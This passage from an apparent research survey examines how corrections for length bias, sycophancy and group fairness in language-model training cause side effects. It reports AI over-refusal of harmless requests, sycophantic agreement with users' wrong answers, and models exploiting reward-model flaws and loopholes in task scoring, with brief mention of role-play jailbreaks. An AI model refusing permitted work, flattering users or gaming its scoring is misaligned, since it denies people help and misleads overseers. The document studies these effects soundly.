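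The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by 12 tokens, and a penalty of 4 brought them back to roughly their original length. At that setting, the changes in accuracy and confidence were in the same direction but at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect. Clear harm appeared only at a penalty of 8, when answers were 22 tokens shorter than before training. That looks more like a reward for brevity than the removal of a bias, although in the worked example even an exact correction reduces length below its starting point. The harm also varied a lot between runs, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at a penalty of 8 was 0.29 to 0.52.

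This result comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and at least one other experiment was more reassuring. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics with penalties on the length of their reasoning. The models took some lazy shortcuts, but the post reports nothing too concerning, and their reasoning became more faithful in a test that plants hints in MMLU questions. Mathematics may be a safer setting because wrong answers are easy to detect, so sounding sure of one earns no reward.

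### Refusals and agreement

A correction against length can favour refusals, because they are short. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted a reward model's training pairs to reduce its bias on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard pairs give the worse answer the more appealing length or formatting. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 14.2 points. But accuracy fell by 44.1 points on one set of harmless requests, where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, because the reweighting had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Reweighting toward a more detailed target, which included separate measures for each domain, raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 10.2 points and changed the training data more subtly.

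That side effect showed up on fixed test pairs, with no policy involved, because the benchmark reports its domains separately. Audit data can expose a particular side effect if somebody thought to include it, but it can't establish that there are no side effects.

Miao and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in trained policies. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao's team applied the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was that they refused requests out of excessive caution. The evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison to an unpenalised policy.

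A penalty on length might also encourage a model to flatter or agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model abandoned an answer when the user questioned it. There was also no reliable link between length and the one-word verdicts that the eight models gave separately on the same posts.

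The reward model in that experiment has other flaws that optimization could exploit. In an independent audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), it gave higher scores for 10 of 17 candidate attributes that a judge model disliked, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

### Testing two published corrections again

Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so Lamparth and colleagues used a less compute-intensive form of optimization to examine the corrections by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues. They had a small model write 64 answers to each prompt, then selected the answer that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without correction.

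On a set of general requests, Huang and colleagues' calibration worked as intended across all answers pooled, reducing the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. A likely reason is that some prompts call for longer answers and their answers also score higher, so subtracting a curve fitted to the pooled data penalises length within each prompt.

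The table gives the correlation within prompts and the percentage of comparisons in which the corrected model's choices beat the uncorrected model's. The judging method adjusts for length.

| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected | Correlation: calibrated | Correlation: direction removed | Wins: calibrated | Wins: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
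| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Calibration made the selected answers significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two. Removing the direction for verbosity helped four models and hurt one. On school mathematics problems, calibration lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the accuracy of the others by less than one point.

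Most of these effects are small, and the judging method doesn't fully remove the influence of length. The researchers used calibration at a single default setting, and three of them had helped develop the competing correction. Picking the best of 64 answers is only a rough substitute for training.

The within-prompt correlation is a better diagnostic than the pooled one, but it doesn't predict well whether the choice of answers improves. The calibrated Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest remaining correlation in the table but chose better answers than before calibration. Removing the direction almost eliminated the correlation for the AllenAI model, but its choices got worse by more than in any other case. Nobody measured confidence or any other untargeted feature here, so the losses could come from substitution or overcorrection.

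### What published work reports, and a checklist

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these it fell only in the new tests just described. Twelve report better outputs from the policy but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate how the correction affects the policy's quality. None of the 30 reports enough to show that its correction succeeded, and none measures confidence in the policy's outputs.

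This is a strict standard, and failing to meet it is weak evidence that a method doesn't work. Some of the twelve came fairly close. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, tracked both answer length and refusals of harmless prompts, and found that refusals rose by at most 0.7 points. *BiasReducer* (2026), a later method, goes further than most. It edits a reward model and then trains two policies from different model families on it, one of which is the Llama model from the length-penalty experiment. It reports less verbosity and sycophancy while preserving answer quality.

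For anyone proposing a correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend these measurements:

- Optimize a policy against the corrected reward, by best-of-N selection or a short training run, and report the change in true reward. The judge should not share the reward model's criteria.
- Report how untargeted features change in the policy's outputs, at minimum length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.
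- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Estimate the correction on more than one kind of audit data, such as human and AI judgements.

The last item matters because a real reward is nonlinear in length. If the score rises steeply with length in one range and falls in another, the estimated reliance depends on how long the audit answers are. In one of the paper's simulations, making the audit answers shorter on average changed the estimated length weight from 1.0 to −1.4. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the first estimate caused harmful substitution, while subtracting the second gave a contaminated success.

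Developers still need these tests when they correct several features at once. The policy has fewer known biases to exploit, but a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. The measurements also compare averages, so if a correction makes half the answers overconfident and the other half too timid, mean confidence may not change.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

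Under the paper's definition, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often doesn't meet this definition, and preference data usually can't show whether it does. Lamparth and colleagues reply that a designer declares a feature spurious by targeting it, so the classification applies even if the designer is wrong.

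That keeps the theorem general, but it also means the framework takes the declared invariance as given. If the declaration is wrong, the error can appear only as a fall in true reward, and it may be mistaken for a correction that was right in principle but too strong. To tell these apart, the paper proposes subtracting only a fraction c of the feature's share and trying many values of c between 0 and 1. If some fraction beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the paper concludes that the feature carried information people cared about.

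The second inference isn't safe. In the overcorrection row of the earlier table, length has no effect on the true reward, yet accuracy falls by 0.6c for every fraction c, so no partial correction helps. Longer answers happened to be more accurate in that starting policy, so rewarding length accidentally rewarded accuracy. The test shows that removing the feature does harm with this policy, but not whether people care about length itself.

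Choosing the true reward also means declaring which features to ignore. The training experiment used accuracy on trivia questions, which leaves out any value users place on shorter answers. The fall in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.41 is too large for shorter answers to justify. At the smaller penalty, some users might accept an accuracy of 0.52 in exchange for answers 16 tokens shorter than without a penalty.

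## Language models trained to ignore what the user believes

Developers often want a language model to ignore the user's opinion, much as they want a reward model to ignore length. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. It is easiest to measure when a model answers a factual question correctly if the user gives no opinion, but switches to a wrong answer if the user mentions believing that answer.

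The case for declaring the user's opinion irrelevant is that it doesn't change the facts, such as the boiling point of water. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that some alignment problems are better viewed as problems of consistency than as a search for the best response. If the model already answers correctly without the opinion, those answers can serve as training data for prompts that include it, so nobody has to write out correct answers. The data also stays current, whereas answers from an older model can lower a newer one to the older one's level and become obsolete when developers change how they want the model to behave.

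Pres and colleagues turn the condition into a score that is 0 when a model gives equivalent answers to two prompts that differ only in the preference the user reveals, and −1 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on which answer is right, so two identical wrong answers also get 0. Partly for this reason, they recommend combining it with an ordinary training objective.

### How consistency training works

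Every version starts with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the question. The cued prompt adds a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", which points to an answer without giving evidence for it. Training then adjusts the model so that it treats the cued prompt as it would the clean one. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compare four versions:

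- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers fine-tune it to give the same answer to the cued prompt. The loss is the negative log probability of that answer.
- Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches internal activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The loss is the average of ‖h(cued) − h₀(clean)‖², where h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original. The average covers every layer, but only the text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts.
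- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word. The loss measures how far the two patterns differ over the text of the question.
- Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches answer rates. The model answers both prompts many times, and reinforcement learning pushes it to give the cued answer equally often with and without the cue.

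In RMCT, each answer to the cued prompt gets a reward of −(p − q)(y − p), where p is the share of answers that pick the cued option when the cue is present, q is the share when it is absent, and y is 1 if this answer picks the cued option and 0 if not. If the model picks the cued option 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, an answer that picks it gets −0.15 and any other answer gets +0.35, so the model learns to pick it less often. Once p equals q, every answer gets zero.

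Another method updates the training signal as the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the current model answer the cued prompt at every step, while a frozen copy of the original sees the clean prompt and scores each token of that answer. The loss is the average of

log P_current(token | cued prompt) − log P_original(token | clean prompt)

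which reaches its minimum of zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

### The reported gains

Irpan and colleagues measured how often a model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. BCT and ACT each raised this rate by roughly 10 to 15 points for four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 27B, for example, went from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and had less room to improve, reaching 89.2% with BCT and 86.7% with ACT. Accuracy on the same exam without suggestions never fell by more than 2.5 points.

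Across three other models, Han and colleagues' method lowered how often the models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. BCT also lowered the scores of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of general ability, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of where they started.

In both studies, every suggestion in the sycophancy tests was wrong, so a model that disregarded users' opinions entirely would do very well. Irpan and colleagues do warn that their models might learn to ignore too much. Their work on jailbreaks gives some reason to worry. These are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. On one benchmark, BCT cut the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests it answered, on a set written to resemble jailbreaks, also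 fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. (Milder training settings did less harm, and developers would normally add examples of harmless requests.)

### What the loss leaves out

All of these losses are lowest when the cue has no effect. That is the right target only if a user's opinion carries no information about the answer, but people who volunteer an answer are often right.

Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives C a probability of 50%, B 30%, and A and D 10% each. The user says B. Users like this one are right 70% of the time, and otherwise pick each wrong option equally often. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each option by the chance that the user would say B if that option were correct: 0.5 × 0.1 for C, 0.3 × 0.7 for B, and 0.1 × 0.1 for A and for D. After rescaling the results to add up to 1, B has 75% and C has 18%, so the model should switch to B. If the model had started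 at 95% for C, 3% for B and 1% each for the others, C would still have 81%. The model should then keep its answer with less confidence, whereas consistency training aims for no change in either case.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, avoid this problem by defining a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer less faithful to truth and evidence. Consistency training penalises the shift whether or not it makes the answer worse.

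BCT can train a model to keep a wrong answer after the user has supplied the right one. Gupta and colleagues used 1,213 training questions, and the user's cue was correct in 239 of them. In 144 of those 239, Gemma answered the clean prompt incorrectly, and BCT trained it to give the same answer when the cue was present.

### Right and wrong cues lose influence together

Gupta and colleagues applied all four methods to two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On new questions that the models could answer correctly by themselves, wrong cues of the kind used in training initially changed the answer about half the time. All four methods reduced this rate, to between 9% and 26% for Gemma and between 4% and 35% for Llama.

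To see how training changed a model's response to correct cues, the researchers took questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. They added a cue for either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The first two columns of figures show how often, in percent, the model followed each kind of cue before and after training.

| Model and method | Followed correct cue | Followed wrong cue | Helpful loss ÷ harmful loss | Wrong-cue following removed, cue first (%) | Wrong-cue following removed, cue last (%) |
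|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 1.26 | 95.1 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 1.23 | 92.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 1.32 | 91.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 1.10 | 92.4 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 | 3.55 | 72.0 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 | 1.33 | 92.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 | 1.36 | 92.0 | 5.4 |
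| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 | 1.24 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This test is demanding because "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether or not B is correct. A model can tell the cues apart only by using its knowledge of the question, and it had answered these questions incorrectly.

The ratio in the middle column comes from a fairer comparison. It divides helpful loss, the drop in following correct cues on questions the model gets wrong by itself, by harmful loss, the drop in following wrong cues on questions it gets right. A model could do well on this comparison by deferring when unsure and keeping its own answer when sure, as in the example with Bayes' rule. Gupta and colleagues count a method as selective if the harmful loss is at least 5 points and the ratio is 0.5 or lower. The ratio was above 1 in every case. Llama's ratio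 under BCT was as high as 3.55 mainly because the harmful loss was only 4 points. The models also followed correct cues more often than wrong ones to begin with, so that rate had further to fall. When each loss is divided by its starting rate, the ratios fall to between 0.84 and 1.06, except for Llama under BCT, where the ratio is 2.30.

The last two columns show that the benefit of training depended heavily on the cue's position. Every training cue came before the question. When the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, most of the benefit disappeared, and Llama trained with BCT followed wrong cues more than it had before training. RMCT retained the most benefit, though Gemma's result partly reflects a tendency to answer D. It answered D to 54% of clean questions in one test, and a model that favors D will seem to resist cues for A, B or C. A stricter count that adjusts for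 this tendency shows a reduction of only 10% when the cue is at the end of the prompt.

Fine-tuning Gemma on its own clean answers, with no cues in the data, achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the type of cue used in training, so some of the effect didn't depend on training with cues. The same control made Llama follow cues more. None of the methods removed the mechanism that carries a cue to the answer, which earlier work had traced to a few attention heads, the units that move information between words. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

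They also tried to make BCT selective by changing its target answers. "Bayes-BCT" samples targets using the calculation above, with users assumed to be right 50% or 80% of the time. "Gold-gated BCT" uses the answer key to keep the model's answer when it is right, correct it when the cue is right, and drop the remaining examples. On Gemma, ordinary BCT had a helpful loss of 38 points and a harmful loss of 30. The losses were 28 and 19 points for Bayes-BCT at 80%, and 24 and 23 for gold-gated BCT. Both changes mostly weakened the training. On Llama, neither clearly reduced wrong-cue following. Placing the training cues at four different positions made BCT work on cues at the end of the prompt, but correct cues still lost their influence.

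These models were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning. But Gupta and colleagues cite a test by Tang and Khanna (2026) in which training equivalent to BCT made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models agree less with users who suggested the correct answer, even though a model that reasons first could check a suggestion before accepting it.

### Sycophancy as a kind of updating

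The trade-off is less surprising if sycophancy is a case of in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of information in the prompt, rather than mainly a way of pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues for this view. Such updating is generally useful. The fault, on this account, is that the model gives a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

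Researchers gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models followed the claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. An unsupported claim still had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

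Shapira and colleagues then compared sycophancy with useful updating. In half of the test questions, the model had initially been wrong and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the same claim from a source described as reliable 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also failed to adopt nearly three quarters of the claims from sources described as reliable.

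Comparing different models gives weak evidence for a trade-off, because a model that is more confident in its answers will resist claims from any source. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after a mitigation. They used system prompts that warned against sycophancy and, for two open-weight models, direct changes to internal activations. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also adopted claims from reliable sources less often. The drops in adoption of user claims and reliable-source claims had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

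They tested for a shared cause by deleting weights in the open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers, using the approximation −w·∂ℓ/∂w averaged over 512 examples. Out of billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary tasks and zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest. Sycophancy fell, even on a new dataset and under new kinds of pressure, while general performance stayed close to the original. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources, even though none appeared in the examples used to choose the weights.

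When the researchers chose 1,000 weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. When they repeated the choice for sycophancy with fresh examples, 70% to 85% were the same, so an overlap of a third is substantial but far from complete.

The deletions are good evidence that, in these two models, some of the same weights support both behaviors, but they don't show that every remedy for sycophancy must reduce useful updating. Shapira and colleagues did not test consistency training, so it remains a guess that the losses Gupta and colleagues found have the same cause. The results also don't show how the models became sycophantic. Training on human approval could have taught them to overweight users' claims, and they could still do this when only a grader will see the answer.

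*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving in to unsupported pressure from revising an answer after real evidence. It reports that common remedies for sycophancy often make models better at resisting pressure but worse at revising after evidence, or the reverse, even when training targets both.

### Consistency with a flawed model

Consistency training copies whatever the model does without the cue, so its value depends on that behavior being good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models they had made sycophantic. They fine-tuned the models on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Many of the models then confirmed wrong answers too.

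Further training with ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Both methods reduced the exploitation of loopholes in how a task is scored, ACT by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani explain that the sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually answered such prompts well. This explanation seems incomplete, since the clean prompt in Africa and Mani's example contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps the models had learned a fixed template of praise and confirmation that they used even then. Averaged over consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a base version of Llama and hardly changed in the version already trained as an assistant. The risk of increasing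 sycophancy is therefore greatest for developers who apply consistency training before other training has dealt with sycophancy.

### How much loss is acceptable?

A defender of consistency training can reply that a bare opinion is weak evidence, and that resisting false claims is worth losing some of the benefit of such opinions. Shapira and colleagues' approach supports this reply, because they judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model that rejects an unsupported claim has made no mistake, even if the claim is true.

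The price depends on who the users are. Let a be the share of conversations in which the model would be right by itself and the user is wrong, and b the share in which the model would be wrong and the user is right. With the losses measured for Gemma under BCT, training changes accuracy by about

0.304a − 0.384b

so it helps only if a is more than 1.26 times b, which is the ratio in the table. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, users are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then a is 0.36, b is 0.06, and training raises accuracy by nearly 9 points. If the model is right 50% of the time and users 70%, as might happen when specialists ask about their own field, a is 0.15, b is 0.35, and accuracy falls by nearly 9 points. Consistency training is easiest to defend for a strong model whose users know less than it does.

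The reply justifies a model's resistance only to unsupported opinions, but the evidence from prompts, steering and deleted weights suggests that this resistance can extend to reliable sources and sound arguments.

A selective method would have to make the model resist a bare opinion when the model has good reason to be confident, give the opinion some weight when it is unsure, and revise readily when the user offers real evidence. It would also have to work wherever the opinion appears in the prompt. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* reports that steering meant to separate sycophancy from rational updating inside the model has produced modest gains that vary between models. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by Qian Wang and colleagues (2026), who use reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time and always reward the correct answer.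 The resulting models keep their performance when the cue is right. But this training needs an answer key, which consistency training was meant to make unnecessary.

An answer key also can't determine how much weight to give a user's claimed expertise or stated confidence. Shapira and colleagues leave that question open because the answer depends on the role people want the system to play and on the stakes.

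## Treating social groups alike when the difference matters

Designers may want an AI system to ignore a person's sex, race or religion because they believe it makes no difference to the task, or because they have decided it should not count even if it predicts something. The two reasons need different evidence.

Suppose a car insurer charges all 20-year-olds the same price. Half are men, who cost the insurer an average of $400 a year in claims, and half are women, who cost $200. If the designer left out sex because they believed it made no difference to claims, they were wrong. A designer who thinks nobody should pay more because of how other people of their sex drive can accept the figures and keep the rule. But if everyone pays $300, each woman pays $100 more than the average woman costs the insurer, and each man pays $100 less than the average man does.

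Data alone can therefore refute a claim that a feature is irrelevant, provided that the recorded outcomes are sound. A claim that a feature is impermissible rests on a moral or legal argument, so data can't refute it. Data can still show what harm a rule against using the feature does and to whom, and can refute a factual premise behind the rule, such as the belief that it helps the worse-off group. The disputes about answer length, and about a user's opinion as a cue, were mostly over whether the feature makes a difference. When designers say a system should ignore social groups, they may mean that group membership is irrelevant or that using it is impermissible, and they often don't say which.

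### Difference awareness in language models

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 favored models that treat all groups alike. Such tests are easy to run, because a researcher only has to swap the group in a question and check whether the answer changes. They catch arbitrary discrimination and need no judgement about history or context. But a model can fail one for correctly saying that the US military draft applies to men and not to women.

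Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks. Each has 1,000 questions whose right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 whose right answer treats them the same. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that the right answer is a matter of fact. In one question, a clothing store bans its staff from wearing headwear, and the model must say which headpiece the store might refuse to allow at an interview. The choices are a baseball cap, a hijab, and an option that treats them alike. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice.

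The other four are normative, so the answer also depends on a stated value. In one question, about a costume contest with a cash prize, the options for who should probably avoid wearing a war bonnet are a Lakota tribal member, a white American, or neither in particular. The stated value is that members of a dominant culture should not profit from the culture of a subordinate one, so the right answer is the white American. The matching question replaces the war bonnet with a tiara, which either person may wear.

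Case law can settle the question about the hijab, but nothing comparable can settle the question about the war bonnet for someone who rejects the value behind it. Wang and colleagues accept that users may choose only the benchmarks whose values they share. A low normative score shows that a model departs from the stated value, and that departure is an error only if the value is right.

The benchmarks yield two scores. Let A be the number of questions the model answers correctly out of the 1,000 that call for a distinction, and W the number of the other 1,000 questions on which the model wrongly makes one.

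difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

Random guessing scores about one third on both measures. A model that always distinguishes between groups, and always picks the right group when there is one, scores 1 on the first measure but only 0.5 on the second. A model that is very reluctant to distinguish, with A = 90 and W = 10, scores 0.09 on the first and 0.9 on the second.

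In late 2024 the researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

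Wang and colleagues then added instructions that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias. One was to answer as if every protected characteristic had been removed from the question, which amounts to a written declaration of invariance. Across four such prompts and three of the larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on the normative benchmarks, where people can disagree about whether the changed answers are errors. On the descriptive benchmarks, the changed answers were clearly wrong. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction, answer that neither sex was.

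Prompts that encouraged models to recognize group differences raised difference awareness on the normative benchmarks but generally lowered contextual awareness, because the models also made distinctions where none applied.

### A missing ability or a simpler rule?

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have difference awareness but score low on these tests because they fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone equally when they must judge whether a difference matters and choose an answer in a single step. Researchers have commonly taken the low scores to mean that models lack the ability.

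They tested this method on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6. The method first gives the model two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. The model outputs which one applies, "liberty" or "difference", and then answers the question. This two-step method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 model-benchmark pairings. One of the four rival methods gave the model two solved examples from the same benchmark.

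The table gives averages over the ten models, in percent. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced each model's own choice of principle with the wrong one or the right one.

| Benchmark | Difference awareness, one step | Difference awareness, two steps | Accuracy on all questions, one step | Accuracy, two steps | Accuracy, wrong principle | Accuracy, right principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
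| Harmful assumptions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 41.0 |
| Harmful phrases | 24.1 | 53.2 | 60.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| Affirmative action | 56.8 | 85.0 | 54.9 | 55.0 | 38.2 | 76.9 |
| Cultural appropriation | 42.9 | 54.3 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

The models improved overall on the first two benchmarks, so their one-step scores had understated what they could do. But most of the gain remained when the researchers supplied the wrong principle. Identifying the right principle therefore can't explain most of the gain, and the study doesn't establish what does.

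On affirmative action, difference awareness rose by 28 points while overall accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy on the questions that call for equal treatment must therefore have fallen by about as much, from roughly 53% to 25%. Eight of the ten models chose "difference" for at least 96% of the questions, although it was right for only half. They had replaced one simple rule with another, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call heuristic displacement. Accuracy rose to 76.9% when the models were given the right principle, so they could often apply the distinction even though they could not reliably make it on their own.

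The one-step answers only partly fit the idea that the models default to equal treatment. As expected, the models got about 96% of the equal-treatment questions right on harmful phrases and about 87% on cultural appropriation, and did poorly on the other questions in those categories. But on harmful assumptions they got only about 25% of the equal-treatment questions right, so they often drew distinctions they shouldn't have.

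Zhang and colleagues also compared the internal activity of seven of the models under the right and the wrong principle to find the units most associated with each. Switching off 100 of these units per layer lowered accuracy on the affirmative action questions by 14.2 points where a distinction was right and by 20.4 points where equal treatment was right. Switching off random units lowered it by 1.4 and 0.4 points. In six of the seven models, the units for equal treatment were the more active set in over 70% of one-step answers. This is decent evidence that the models represent both principles, but some of the units may respond only to the words "liberty" and "difference", since the researchers found them by changing those words.

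The study makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. But the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found remains, because the models still had trouble telling when a difference matters. Instructions against bias can also still lower difference awareness. Three follow-up prompts, two of which told the model to avoid bias, cut GPT-5.6-Luna's average difference awareness on affirmative action from 76.8% to 24.8%. But on harmful phrases, the prompts raised GLM-5.1's score from 13.1% to 49.5%.

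### Kidney function

Doctors have faced the same choice with equations that long predate language models. To assess a patient's kidneys, laboratories estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. The estimate depends on age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 2009, a widely used equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. An estimate of 55, below the usual threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease, became 64 if the patient was Black.

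Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, developed replacements because they considered race in these equations "a social and not a biologic construct". They checked the new equations against directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 14.3% of them Black. The table gives the median error for each creatinine-based version, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. A minus sign means that the equation underestimated kidney function.

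| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| Race factor dropped, rest unchanged | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.5 |

Refitting spread the error between the groups but hardly narrowed the gap, so the factual claim that race adds nothing once we know creatinine, age and sex is false on these data. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, also found that equations with a race term tended to overestimate GFR in Black people. The largest underestimate in the review, 12.3, came from an equation that researchers had fitted with race and then used without its race factor.

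The case for removing the race factor rests partly on the risk that it makes estimates of kidney function too high in Black patients, which can delay a diagnosis. A Brazilian consensus statement, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in clinical practice*, objects that the factor may leave kidney disease undiagnosed in these patients and does not account for people who identify as multiracial. The equations without race also help Black patients qualify for transplant waiting lists, according to *Performance of Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*.

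However, according to POCN's research summary *Race-Free eGFR Equations With Creatinine and Cystatin C Improve CKD Accuracy*, the refitted creatinine equation raises the projected prevalence of kidney disease among Black adults. Some of those extra diagnoses will presumably be wrong, because the equation underestimates Black adults' GFR. For patients who are not Black, the risk is that real disease will look milder than it is.

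A task force of two US kidney organizations recommended that all US laboratories adopt the refitted equation immediately. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included consequences for care and patient-centeredness as well as accuracy. The task force also encouraged wider use of cystatin C, a second substance in the blood. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both creatinine and cystatin C, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between groups, so the added measurement provided much of the correction that race had provided.

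### Cancer risk

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) had no such substitute in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White. A family history of the disease is a standard warning sign. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report one (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they had more cancer.

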